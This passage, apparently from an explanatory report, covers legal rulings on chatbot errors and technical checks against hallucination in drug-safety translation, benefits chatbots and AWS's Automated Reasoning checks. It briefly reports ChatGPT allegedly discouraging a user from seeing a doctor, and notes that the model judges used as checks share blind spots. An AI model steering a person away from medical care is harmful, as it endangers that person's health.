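Companies often warn that their chatbots make mistakes, but none of these rulings settles how much legal protection a clear warning gives. Air Canada claimed that terms in its tariff protected it but never produced them, so Rivers had no disclaimer to assess.

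Google argued in Munich that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a statement's author usually remains liable even if readers could disprove it by further research. It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. But it noted that the summary contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so a prominent one might have made a difference. The judges were sceptical of this, because a summary that users had to check link by link would lose much of its value. Aesthetify made a similar argument about its customers and also lost.

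A disclaimer can even be used as evidence against the company. Nippon cites a change to OpenAI's usage policies that told users not to rely on ChatGPT for legal advice. According to the National Law Review, the insurer presents this as proof that OpenAI foresaw the danger and responded by adding a sentence to its terms instead of safeguards to the product. Nippon also has an advantage because it is not suing as a user and presumably never agreed to those terms for the conversations at issue.

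A disclaimer can probably do no more than reduce what a company owes. Under AB 316, for instance, OpenAI could still argue that someone who ignored a clear warning shares the blame.

A notice that AI can be wrong helps the user less, because it appears under every answer and doesn't show which ones are wrong. In *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, the law firm Foley & Lardner recommends such notices and cites studies in which people who knew that AI can be wrong checked its output more carefully. That helps only if they can check. Moffatt could have clicked on the link, but Winters would have needed a doctor, and he says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeing one. Asking a person doesn't always work either. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule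 about applying before travel.

### "Less than 1 per 100,000"

Advertising encourages people to rely on products even when disclaimers tell them not to. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals sent it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

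On 18 September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, calling its hallucination figures "likely inaccurate" and saying that they may have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The announcement gives no corrected rate, so the public still doesn't know how often the summaries were wrong. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the company said this was not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive.

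The settlement terms govern how Pieces may describe its accuracy, but do not set a maximum error rate. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that for five years, whenever the company advertises an accuracy figure, it must say what the figure means and how it was calculated. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations, the risks to patients, the kind of data and models used for training, and the misuses that make errors more likely.

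A buyer would need at least four details to interpret "less than 1 per 100,000". The first is whether Pieces counted summaries or sentences. Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 summaries a year, each with 29 sentences, the average length of the AI-written notes that Asgari and colleagues tested. The hospital should expect less than one severe hallucination a year if the rate is per summary, but could have up to 29 if it is per sentence.

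The buyer also needs to know what "severe" means. Asgari and colleagues classed a hallucination as major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and their results work out to about 650 major hallucinations per 100,000 sentences. They tested a different system, so this doesn't show that Pieces was wrong. But a company that counted only errors likely to kill someone could report a far lower rate for the same summaries.

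The reported error rate also depends on who looked for the errors. Reviewers who miss three quarters of them will report a quarter of the true rate, and the vendor's own staff have a reason to count a doubtful sentence as correct.

The last detail is the sample. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations at all, they would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen items to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000:

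0.99999^300,000 ≈ 5%.

At one minute per item, this would take 5,000 hours. The items would also have to resemble the hospital's own cases, because a low rate on routine admissions is weak evidence of a low rate on complicated ones.

A hospital could act on a claim like this one, even though it sounds much worse than the figure Pieces advertised: "Two physicians from outside the company compared 2,000 consecutive discharge summaries with the full records. In 14 summaries (0.7%) they found a false statement that could have changed treatment."

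The settlement's disclosure rule should require Pieces to reveal most of these details, but the company can avoid the rule by hiring an independent auditor whose findings support the advertised claim. A hospital would then know that an auditor had confirmed the number, but might not learn what the number measured.

### Why companies add checks and keep records

An award of $812, as in *Moffatt*, is unlikely to persuade an airline to pay for a system that checks every answer. The risk grows when a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to thousands of customers, though most of them will never sue. A court order like the one in Hamm is a stronger incentive, because repeating the false claim can then cost the company far more than $812.

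How much good records help a company depends on the kind of claim. DLA Piper thinks courts may effectively be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable no matter how careful they were. But *Moffatt* was decided on negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had. With records of how it had tested its chatbot and corrected known errors, it would at least have had an argument. The Munich injunction did not require fault, so records of careful testing would not have prevented it; the company would have had to catch the false statement. Fault does matter if a company breaks such an order, because the fines in the Hamm judgment apply only to culpable breaches.

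Some companies may worry that a log of known errors will be used against them, as Aesthetify's repair was, but missing records can also hurt them. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, while Air Canada provided no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been. Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure.

Vendors also need records to support their sales claims. A vendor that must explain how it calculated an error rate has to keep the sample, the reviewers' decisions and the definition of a severe error. If it wants to keep advertising that rate after the model changes, it has to test again.

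Staff at hospitals and law firms hold professional licences, and a vendor's disclaimer does not relieve them of the duty to check what an AI tool produces. Courts have already sanctioned lawyers who filed hallucinated cases, whichever tool produced them. The Texas Attorney General told hospitals to consider whether AI products are appropriate and to train their employees accordingly. To show that it did so, a hospital needs to know which draft the software produced, which records it used, who reviewed the draft and what they changed.

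## Guardrails in a drug-safety system

Aesthetify added a word filter to its chatbot only after a complaint. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) instead decided first which error must never get through, then built a check to stop it. They released the work as a preprint and later published it in *Scientific Reports*. The drug company GSK funded the work and supplied the data.

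### Why the drug name has to be right

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and review of reports of harm from medicines and vaccines. Trials before approval can't reveal every side effect, so companies and regulators rely on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected reactions afterwards. A valid report needs at least an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected product. Analysts then look for products that are reported with the same problem unusually often.

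This search depends on knowing which drug is under suspicion, as Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*. If a case of liver failure after drug A is entered in the database under drug B, it adds a false warning sign for drug B and removes a real one for drug A. If the drug name is missing, the case may not count towards any warning.

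Hakim and colleagues treat an invented or mistranslated drug name as a "never event", a term hospitals use for serious mistakes that are wholly preventable. They want to remove such names before a human reviewer reads the text, because a reviewer who corrects a false name may later remember it as true.

### From Japanese reports to English text

GSK's safety staff work from English narratives, but many reports arrive in Japanese, as a mix of free text and structured fields such as age, sex and seriousness. To translate them, the team fine-tuned mt5-xl, a multilingual language model. The training data came from 131,037 GSK reports in four languages, 58,855 of them Japanese, each with an English version by an outside contractor. Two other models did far worse after the same training, with perplexities of 113 and 131, compared with 1.43 for mt5-xl. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally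 likely tokens a model chooses between at each step.

Bilingual experts checked 210 of the contractor's translations and found only 29 with nothing added or missing. Training on such pairs may well teach a model that an English report can contain details the Japanese one lacks.

### Hard and soft guardrails

A hard guardrail gives a yes-or-no result and stops any output that fails. A soft guardrail gives a score that suggests where a person should look. The GSK system has one hard guardrail and two soft ones.

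The first check is soft and runs before translation. It converts the incoming document into an embedding and measures its distance from the most similar reports in the training data. A Wikipedia article, for example, should be far from all of them. Staff can set a distance beyond which the system discards a document or sends it for review. This distance measures only how unusual a document is, so a typical-looking report with no identifiable patient could still pass.

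After translation, the hard guardrail searches the original report and its translation for drug and vaccine names in GSK's drug dictionary, treating a brand name and its generic name as a match. If a name appears in only one text, the system takes the report out of normal processing so that a person or another program can correct it. The system compares adverse events in the same way, using MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms.

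The last check is soft and marks passages where the model was uncertain. For each token, it computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to 0. If four tokens share it equally, the entropy is 2 bits. The system highlights the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy, using darker shades for the top 5% and 1%. Because it ranks tokens within each report, it highlights the same share of them in a good translation as in a bad one.

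### One report with an invented name

In one of the preprint's examples, a baby brought up about half a dose of the oral vaccine Rotarix shortly after receiving it, was given a replacement and had no further problems. The English version could add that the baby had also received RotaTeq, a rival vaccine that the Japanese report never mentions.

The first check passes the report because the Japanese original is an ordinary case report and the error doesn't exist yet. The name comparison then finds Rotarix in both texts but RotaTeq only in the English, so it stops the report. The entropy check might highlight "RotaTeq" if the model had given several names similar probabilities, but it wouldn't if the model had strongly favoured the wrong name.

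Small changes to the example show how narrow the hard guardrail is:

| Error in the English text | Result of the drug-name check |
|---|---|
| RotaTeq added | Stopped: no match in the Japanese |
| RotaTeq in place of Rotarix | Stopped: each text has an unmatched name |
| "Rotavexin", a non-existent vaccine, added | Passed: the name isn't in the dictionary |
| Rotarix spelled correctly once and wrongly once | Passed: the correct spelling provides the match |
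| "Full dose" in place of "half dose" | Passed: the drug names agree |

The third row is the most surprising, because the check looks for listed names and so does not recognize a fictitious drug name as a drug. It would catch "Rotavexin" only if that name had replaced Rotarix, because the Japanese name would then have no match.

### What the evaluation found

Drug-safety experts compared 210 of the model's translations with corrected English versions. Two people reviewed each case, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

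| Finding | Cases out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 (60%) |
| Wrong or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 149 (71%) |
| Wrong date or time | 135 (64%) |
| Wrong dosage | 34 (16%) |
| Clinically accurate overall | 73 (35%) |

The preprint's main text gives slightly different figures for some of these errors, such as 66% instead of 71% for adverse events. Either way, the translations were too poor to use without a full human review. The model is old, and current ones would presumably translate much better.

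The team tested the drug-name check on 20 cases chosen at random from the 210. The check caught every drug name that the reviewers had marked as a spontaneous hallucination. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Even if each case had contained one invented name, catching all 20 would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. An earlier pilot with 20 cases was misleading, finding wrong drug information in only 10% of translations, compared with 60% in the full evaluation.

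The check's design is the better reason to trust it, because a program that compares two lists will always flag a correctly spelled, listed name that has no match. The errors it misses are also predictable, and in this test they included misspelled drug names.

Hakim and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for whole reports, but when they ran the comparison on the contractor's translations, many cases had a large share of unmatched adverse events. They suggest this is because adverse events are often described in ordinary words, which can be translated in several ways. A hard guardrail on adverse events could therefore stop many acceptable reports.

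The input check was only moderately reliable. The team mixed 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports, with real reports. The score would rank an unsuitable document as more unusual than a real report about 80% of the time. That may be good enough to rank documents for review, but automatic rejection could discard genuine reports of harm.

Clinically accurate translations tended to have higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, the reverse of what a useful warning signal would show. This may be because the model was most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. The comparison used averages for whole reports, so it doesn't show whether the highlighted words were wrong. Still, it gives reviewers little reason to check unhighlighted text less carefully.

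### When a listed name is still the wrong one

Later research confirms that checking a model's output against a list works well for catching invented entries but poorly for other mistakes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models assigned codes from SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of medical terms, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist, and a program can remove all of these by looking them up in the catalogue.

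But most of the wrong codes were real. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the exact phrases to code, about 14% of its codes did not exist, 45% were correct and 41% were real codes for something else. Even with the non-existent codes removed, nearly half of the rest would be wrong. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, a company with a competing product, and used that product to help create the answer key.

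Making the models choose from five retrieved codes almost eliminated invented codes, but Opus 4.6 then found the correct code for only 25% of the terms, down from 55% when it picked out the terms and wrote the codes from memory.

The list can also include drugs that are no longer on the market. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose formerly correct answers are drugs that are now banned or withdrawn. All the tested models often chose those drugs. A system of five cooperating agents, including a safety audit, reduced the error rate by about 53%, leaving almost half of the errors.

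*What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 answers in which models had treated a fictitious drug as real and found that 79% of them contained information about real drugs. The models commonly assumed the fictitious name was another name for an existing medicine. Each statement might then be true of some drug, so a reviewer who checked the statements but not the name could find support for them.

Catching wrong doses and dates requires comparing more than names. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a program that splits a clinical summary into small statements, each with a subject, a value and a time, and uses fixed rules to compare them with the patient's record. The rules cover rare and specialised areas poorly, and the program depends on splitting the text correctly. A similar program could catch "full dose"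 in the Rotarix report.

### Whether uncertainty flags help reviewers

Entropy is a poor guide to errors in other medical texts too. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) had language models reread discharge summaries in which experts had marked the unsupported passages. Token entropy scored 0.43 to 0.54 at identifying unsupported tokens in the main comparison, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This makes sense because entropy measures how many continuations seem plausible. It can be high when "physician" and "doctor" are both likely and either would be correct, and low for a standard phrase about follow-up that nobody arranged.

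Xiao and colleagues did much better by running each summary through the model twice, once with the patient's record and once without it. If the record barely changes the probability of a word, the word may not come from the record. A detector trained on this change in probability and other internal signals scored 0.81 to 0.94. But only about 2% of the tokens in the AI-written summaries were unsupported, so false alarms remained common. Averaged over different levels of detector strictness, fewer than a third of the tokens flagged in those summaries were unsupported.

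Even an accurate flag helps only if it makes people check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw uncertain words highlighted agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% versus 67%), but were no more accurate (65% versus 66%). They may have agreed more because the words without highlighting looked verified.

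Another group saw a separate uncertainty score for each step of the AI's argument. They opened the links in the answer on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores. Drug-safety experts might use such flags better, but a developer would need to test this before treating highlighting as a safeguard.

### Why the method is harder to apply to advice

The drug-name check works because a translation can be compared with its source text using a dictionary and the simple rule that both texts should name the same drugs. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a systematic review, similarly describes narrow medication-safety tasks with structured reference standards as more practical than fully automated drug-safety reasoning.

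Some legal work has the same advantages. Comparing the names in the New Mexico murder brief with those in the trial transcript would have exposed the four invented people, but not the false testimony attributed to real witnesses.

Medical advice has no source text to check it against. A good answer to a question about chest pain may name drugs that the patient never mentioned, so a guardrail that blocks any drug name missing from the input would reject it. Looking up a recommended drug in a dictionary can confirm that it exists, but not that this patient should take it or that the advice is complete.

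*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a drug lookup might prevent only a small share of a model's errors. The researchers had a model review the coded records of 277 patients, and a clinician judged the results. Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual. A lookup could have caught five of those, which were false statements about what a medicine contained, such as the claim that the heart drug Monomil XL included clopidogrel.

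Most of the other failures came from applying correct knowledge badly. For example, a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, which the clinician considered inappropriate for someone in her condition. Every drug was real and relevant to heart disease, so a dictionary check would not have flagged the error.

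More elaborate rules have a similar limit. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tested five rule-based checks on clinical models, including whether an answer was complete and whether the model had exceeded its authority. Without the checks, 24.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to 2,935 scenarios broke a rule. With the checks but no option to withhold an answer, 2.4% of the answers that reached the user still broke one. When the system could withhold a failed answer and refer the case to a clinician, no rule-breaking answers reached the user.

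An emergency physician then reviewed 50 results from the same model. The system had stopped 20 of them and given the user only a message to consult a clinician. None of these 20 was potentially harmful, but all lacked critical information. A hard guardrail in medical advice therefore needs someone available to take over. Of the 30 answers that passed every check, the physician judged five potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an inappropriate drug.

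## Checks that enterprises add on top of retrieval

A company that answers questions about its own rules can check each answer against a document, which gives it an advantage over one that gives medical advice. Air Canada's chatbot stated a refund rule that contradicted the airline's web page, and comparing the two could have stopped the answer. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues recommend several checks for EY, an accounting and consulting firm, including limits on scope, retrieval from approved documents, tests of whether the sources support each claim, required citations, abstention and human review.

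### One question about physiotherapy

Suppose an employee asks a benefits chatbot in November, "I started on 1 October. Will our health plan pay for physiotherapy on my knee this month?" Under clause 4.2 of this made-up plan, the plan pays for up to 20 sessions a year with a doctor's referral. Under clause 7.1, that cover starts three months after the employee's first day, so the right answer is that the plan won't pay for sessions before 1 January.

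| Step | What happens to the question | Error the step can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope filter | Passes, because it is about benefits | Answers on subjects outside the documents, such as what is wrong with the knee |
| Retrieval | The system fetches clauses 4.2 and 7.1 from this year's booklet | Terms the model would otherwise invent or take from an old plan |
| Sufficiency test | A model judges whether the clauses are enough to answer | A guess based on, say, a list of local physiotherapists |
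| Generation | The model writes an answer and cites a clause for each statement | None, but the later checks need the citations |
| Splitting | A program breaks the answer into single claims | None, but a false claim can no longer hide among true ones |
| Grounding check | A model compares each claim with the clauses | "30 sessions" where the booklet has 20 |
| Citation lookup | A program finds each cited clause in the booklet | A clause that doesn't exist |
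| Rule check | A program applies the waiting period to the start date | "You are covered this month" |
| Decision | The system releases the answer, abstains or transfers the question to staff | Anything an earlier step flagged |

With several steps, a later one can catch an error that earlier ones missed. For example, if the retriever finds clause 4.2 but misses clause 7.1, the model may answer that the plan will pay for 20 sessions with a referral. The sufficiency test could miss the gap, since clause 4.2 seems to settle the question by itself. The grounding check finds support for the answer in clause 4.2, and the citation lookup confirms that the clause exists. The rule check can still catch the error because its rules come from the whole booklet, regardless of what the retriever found.

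What happens next should depend on which check failed. If a statement in the answer is unsupported, the system can search again and rewrite the answer. If the booklet doesn't cover the case, the chatbot should decline to answer. If the employee is disputing a refused claim, a person should take over.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

Retrieval can make a model less likely to abstain from answering. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study done largely at Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues asked models questions with and without retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without the text and on 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject may raise a model's confidence, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

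"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" defines a text as sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The test requires only the question and the text, so a system can run it before writing an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

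When the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. When it was sufficient, they still made errors, and again usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions. Better retrieval would therefore have removed only some of the errors.

Abstaining whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly, they believe, from what the models had learned in training. They therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict which answers were hallucinations, and withheld the riskiest. The largest gains in the share of correct answers among those given ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the questions. For one model and question set, adding the sufficiency label did no better than using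 the confidence estimate alone.

Abstaining whenever retrieval fails to find the relevant text works better for questions about a company's health plan than for trivia. Facts about films and capital cities are common in training data, but a private benefits booklet presumably isn't there, so a correct answer without the right clause would be a lucky guess. A benefits chatbot could therefore apply the rule strictly and lose few good answers.

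### How a grounding check scores an answer

A grounding check looks for claims that have no basis in the source and claims that conflict with it. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) calls the first kind baseless information. For example, a company gym is baseless if the booklet never mentions one, while "30 sessions" conflicts with what the booklet says.

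Among the common designs that *GSAR* (2026) reviews is a small classifier trained to label an answer as hallucinated or not when given the source. Another, called RAGAS, has a language model split the answer into short statements and judge each one against the retrieved text. The score is

supported statements ÷ all statements.

Every statement has the same weight in the score, so an answer with nine supported statements and one unsupported one scores 0.9. It would pass a threshold of 0.7 even if the unsupported statement was "you are covered this month". For questions about cover, it would be safer to hold back any answer with an unsupported statement about what the plan pays.

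Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division (AWS) for building AI applications, offers a ready-made grounding check. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check gives each answer separate scores for grounding in the source and relevance to the question. In AWS's example, a bank's document sets a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the card's transaction charge, and the answer gives 23.99%. The answer is relevant but ungrounded, because the document gives that figure for a different charge.

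The company sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and the guardrail can block any answer that falls below either threshold. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational uses on the "Standard" version of the check. The stricter "Classic" version lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. It might penalise the correct answer about the knee, because the booklet never mentions 1 January and the chatbot has to work out that date from the employee's first day.

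To choose a threshold, a developer needs a sample of answers that people have marked as good or bad. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes trying thresholds from 0 to 1 and keeping the one with the highest F1, the score that balances precision and recall. This works for comparing detectors, but F1 doesn't measure how much harm an error does. A benefits department that worries about wrongly telling someone an operation is covered should choose a higher threshold and accept more false alarms. It also has to retest the threshold when the check changes, since AWS warns that the two versions of its check can score the same answer differently.

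### How well the checks perform

Hallucination detectors score much higher on errors that a model was asked to write than on unintended ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model as a detector. It achieved an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a benchmark whose wrong answers a language model wrote on request. No detector reached 0.7 on unintended errors.

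The benchmarks with natural errors included RAGTruth, which uses short web passages, and the team's own TRIVIA+, which includes much longer documents. In the table, "caught" is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flagged, and "correct flags" is the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated. SelfCheckGPT checks several answers to the same question for inconsistencies.

| Detector | RAGTruth: caught | RAGTruth: correct flags | TRIVIA+: caught | TRIVIA+: correct flags |
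|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 85.6% | 48.2% | 82.1% | 60.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.9% | 21.3% | 72.8% | 62.9% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 64.4% | 77.2% | 58.1% |

The judge's results on TRIVIA+ imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the good answers. Newer judges may do better, and some of the apparent mistakes could be errors in the human labels. After training, individual annotators were only about 77% accurate, so the team combined several votes on each answer. Most of the researchers work at Amazon, but the team did not test Bedrock's check.

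Every detector did worse with long documents. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on texts over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is only a page or two, and a benefits booklet is usually far longer. Checking an answer against only the relevant clause would be easier, but could miss an exception elsewhere in the booklet.

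Small specialised checkers perform at a similar level. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that its model caught 77.7% of hallucinations on RAGTruth and passed 90.7% of the supported claims. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates, and the model averaged 75.7% on it across several benchmarks, compared with 76.5% and 77.4% for two competing checkers.

Comparing embeddings is much less reliable. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set embedding-based detectors to catch nearly all hallucinations and found that they also flagged 88% of the good answers on RAGTruth and 100% on HaluEval. Since a fine-tuned model was almost perfect on HaluEval, the method must be at fault. A program that compares only general meaning treats "the plan pays for 20 sessions" as nearly the same as "the plan pays for 30 sessions".

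### What a check leaves behind

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them contain an error. A check catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good answers:

| | Contains an error | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Released | 20 | 855 | 875 |

The error rate among the answers that users see falls from 10% to 2.3%. In general, if e is the error rate before the check, c the share of errors caught and f the share of good answers wrongly flagged, the rate after the check is

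e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

More than a third of the flagged answers (45 of 125) were fine. If a staff member spends three minutes on each flag, reviewing the 125 flags from the 1,000 answers takes just over six hours.

The false-alarm rate affects this workload far more than it affects safety. With the Claude judge's rates on TRIVIA+, the check would leave about 18 errors among 658 released answers, or 2.7%, which is close to the 2.3% above. But it would flag about 342 answers, roughly 260 of them good, and the staff would need 17 hours to review them.

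### Why a second check may add little

A second check with the same rates, run on the 875 released answers, would catch 16 of the remaining 20 errors and wrongly flag another 43 good answers if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. That would leave 4 errors among the 816 answers still released, or 0.5%.

If the second check has the same blind spots as the first, the company pays for it without catching any of the 20 errors. The check may still flag another 43 good answers, which makes the chatbot less useful and raises the error rate among released answers slightly, to 2.4%.

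Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. A model that judges another model's answers will therefore tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

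*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that newer models that grade essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers also often make the same mistakes as each other. It tested three language models and Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities instead of text. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds for deciding which cases to pass on.

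Those judges were grading quality, and some of their shared "errors" may come from applying the criteria more strictly than the human raters did. The errors of two grounding checks might overlap less. A company can test this by running both on answers with known errors and counting how many of the first check's misses the second one catches. A citation lookup or a rule check is more likely to catch errors the first check misses, because neither relies on a language model for the final verdict.

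### From a policy document to formal rules

Bedrock also sells a rule check, called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, AWS's own account of the system, describe how it works. First, a language model goes through the policy document in sections and translates it into variables and logical rules. Clause 7.1 might become:

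if monthsEmployed < 3, then physiotherapyCovered = false.

The software merges variables that mean the same thing but come from different sections. Staff can then read the rules in structured English, correct them and write test questions with known answers.

When the chatbot answers an employee, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables. For the knee question, the premise is monthsEmployed = 1. If the chatbot wrongly replied that the plan would pay, the conclusion is physiotherapyCovered = true. A program called a solver then works out whether the rules allow this combination. The main results are:

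- **Valid:** the conclusion follows from the rules and the premise.
- **Invalid:** the conclusion contradicts them, as it does here.
- **Satisfiable:** the conclusion could be true or false, depending on something the conversation doesn't include.
- **Impossible:** the premise itself contradicts the rules.
- **Translation ambiguous:** the three translations don't agree closely enough.

If the employee hadn't given a start date, the result would be "satisfiable". The solver would produce one case in which the plan pays and one in which it doesn't, and the chatbot could use the difference to ask when the employee started.

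A solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park with senior discounts, taxes, and credits that visitors can buy below face value. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough to get in. Two Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found that buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total cost down to $35.34.

### What "99%" refers to

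AWS's August 2025 launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, doesn't define "verification accuracy". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) instead uses "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which a buyer could easily take to mean that the system recognises 99% of correct answers.

The research paper by An and colleagues reports 99.4% for something else, which it calls soundness:

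soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked).

The team checked 563 question-answer pairs three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The system approved wrong answers in 10 of them, or 0.6%. Soundness counts only this kind of error, so a program that never approved anything would score 100%. The system also approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), and 42.4% of all its decisions were right.

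These are AWS's own measurements of its system and some alternatives:

| Method | Soundness | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 86.3% |
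| MiniCheck, a small grounding checker | 88.5% | 34.9% | 84.4% |

The strict setting lets through the fewest wrong answers of the five. At the same rates, if 100 of 1,000 benefits answers were wrong, it would approve about 136 answers, including about two wrong ones. The other 864 would have to be revised or sent to a person. An and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade in regulated industries, where a false promise does more harm than a delay. They chose soundness because customers who run chatbots wanted to know what share of all requests lead to a wrong approval.

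Nobody corrected the rules in the test. In a separate case study, people spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy. The share of correct answers approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The case study had only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%.

A language model can also revise a rejected answer using the solver's feedback. When the team tested this with policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the system judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

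### What falls outside the rules

A "valid" result covers only what the rules' variables represent. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system might approve this if the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. Similarly, the physiotherapy rules could approve an answer that describes the cover correctly but adds a made-up telephone number for booking.

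The checks return a finding but don't block anything themselves, so the company's own software has to handle the finding. They work only in US English and can't detect that an answer is off topic.

The translation from ordinary language into logic is the weakest part, because a solver will draw logically valid conclusions even from a wrong rule. Ryanair's policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later, including one for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. The system then labelled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible", and someone had to repair the rule. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced tools that automate some of these repairs, though according to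 AWS the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) checked models' translations of Texas statutes into logic by having the models translate the logic back into English and then into logic again. A solver tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. A mismatch indicates a translation error, but the check misses errors when a model misinterprets a clause the same way both times.

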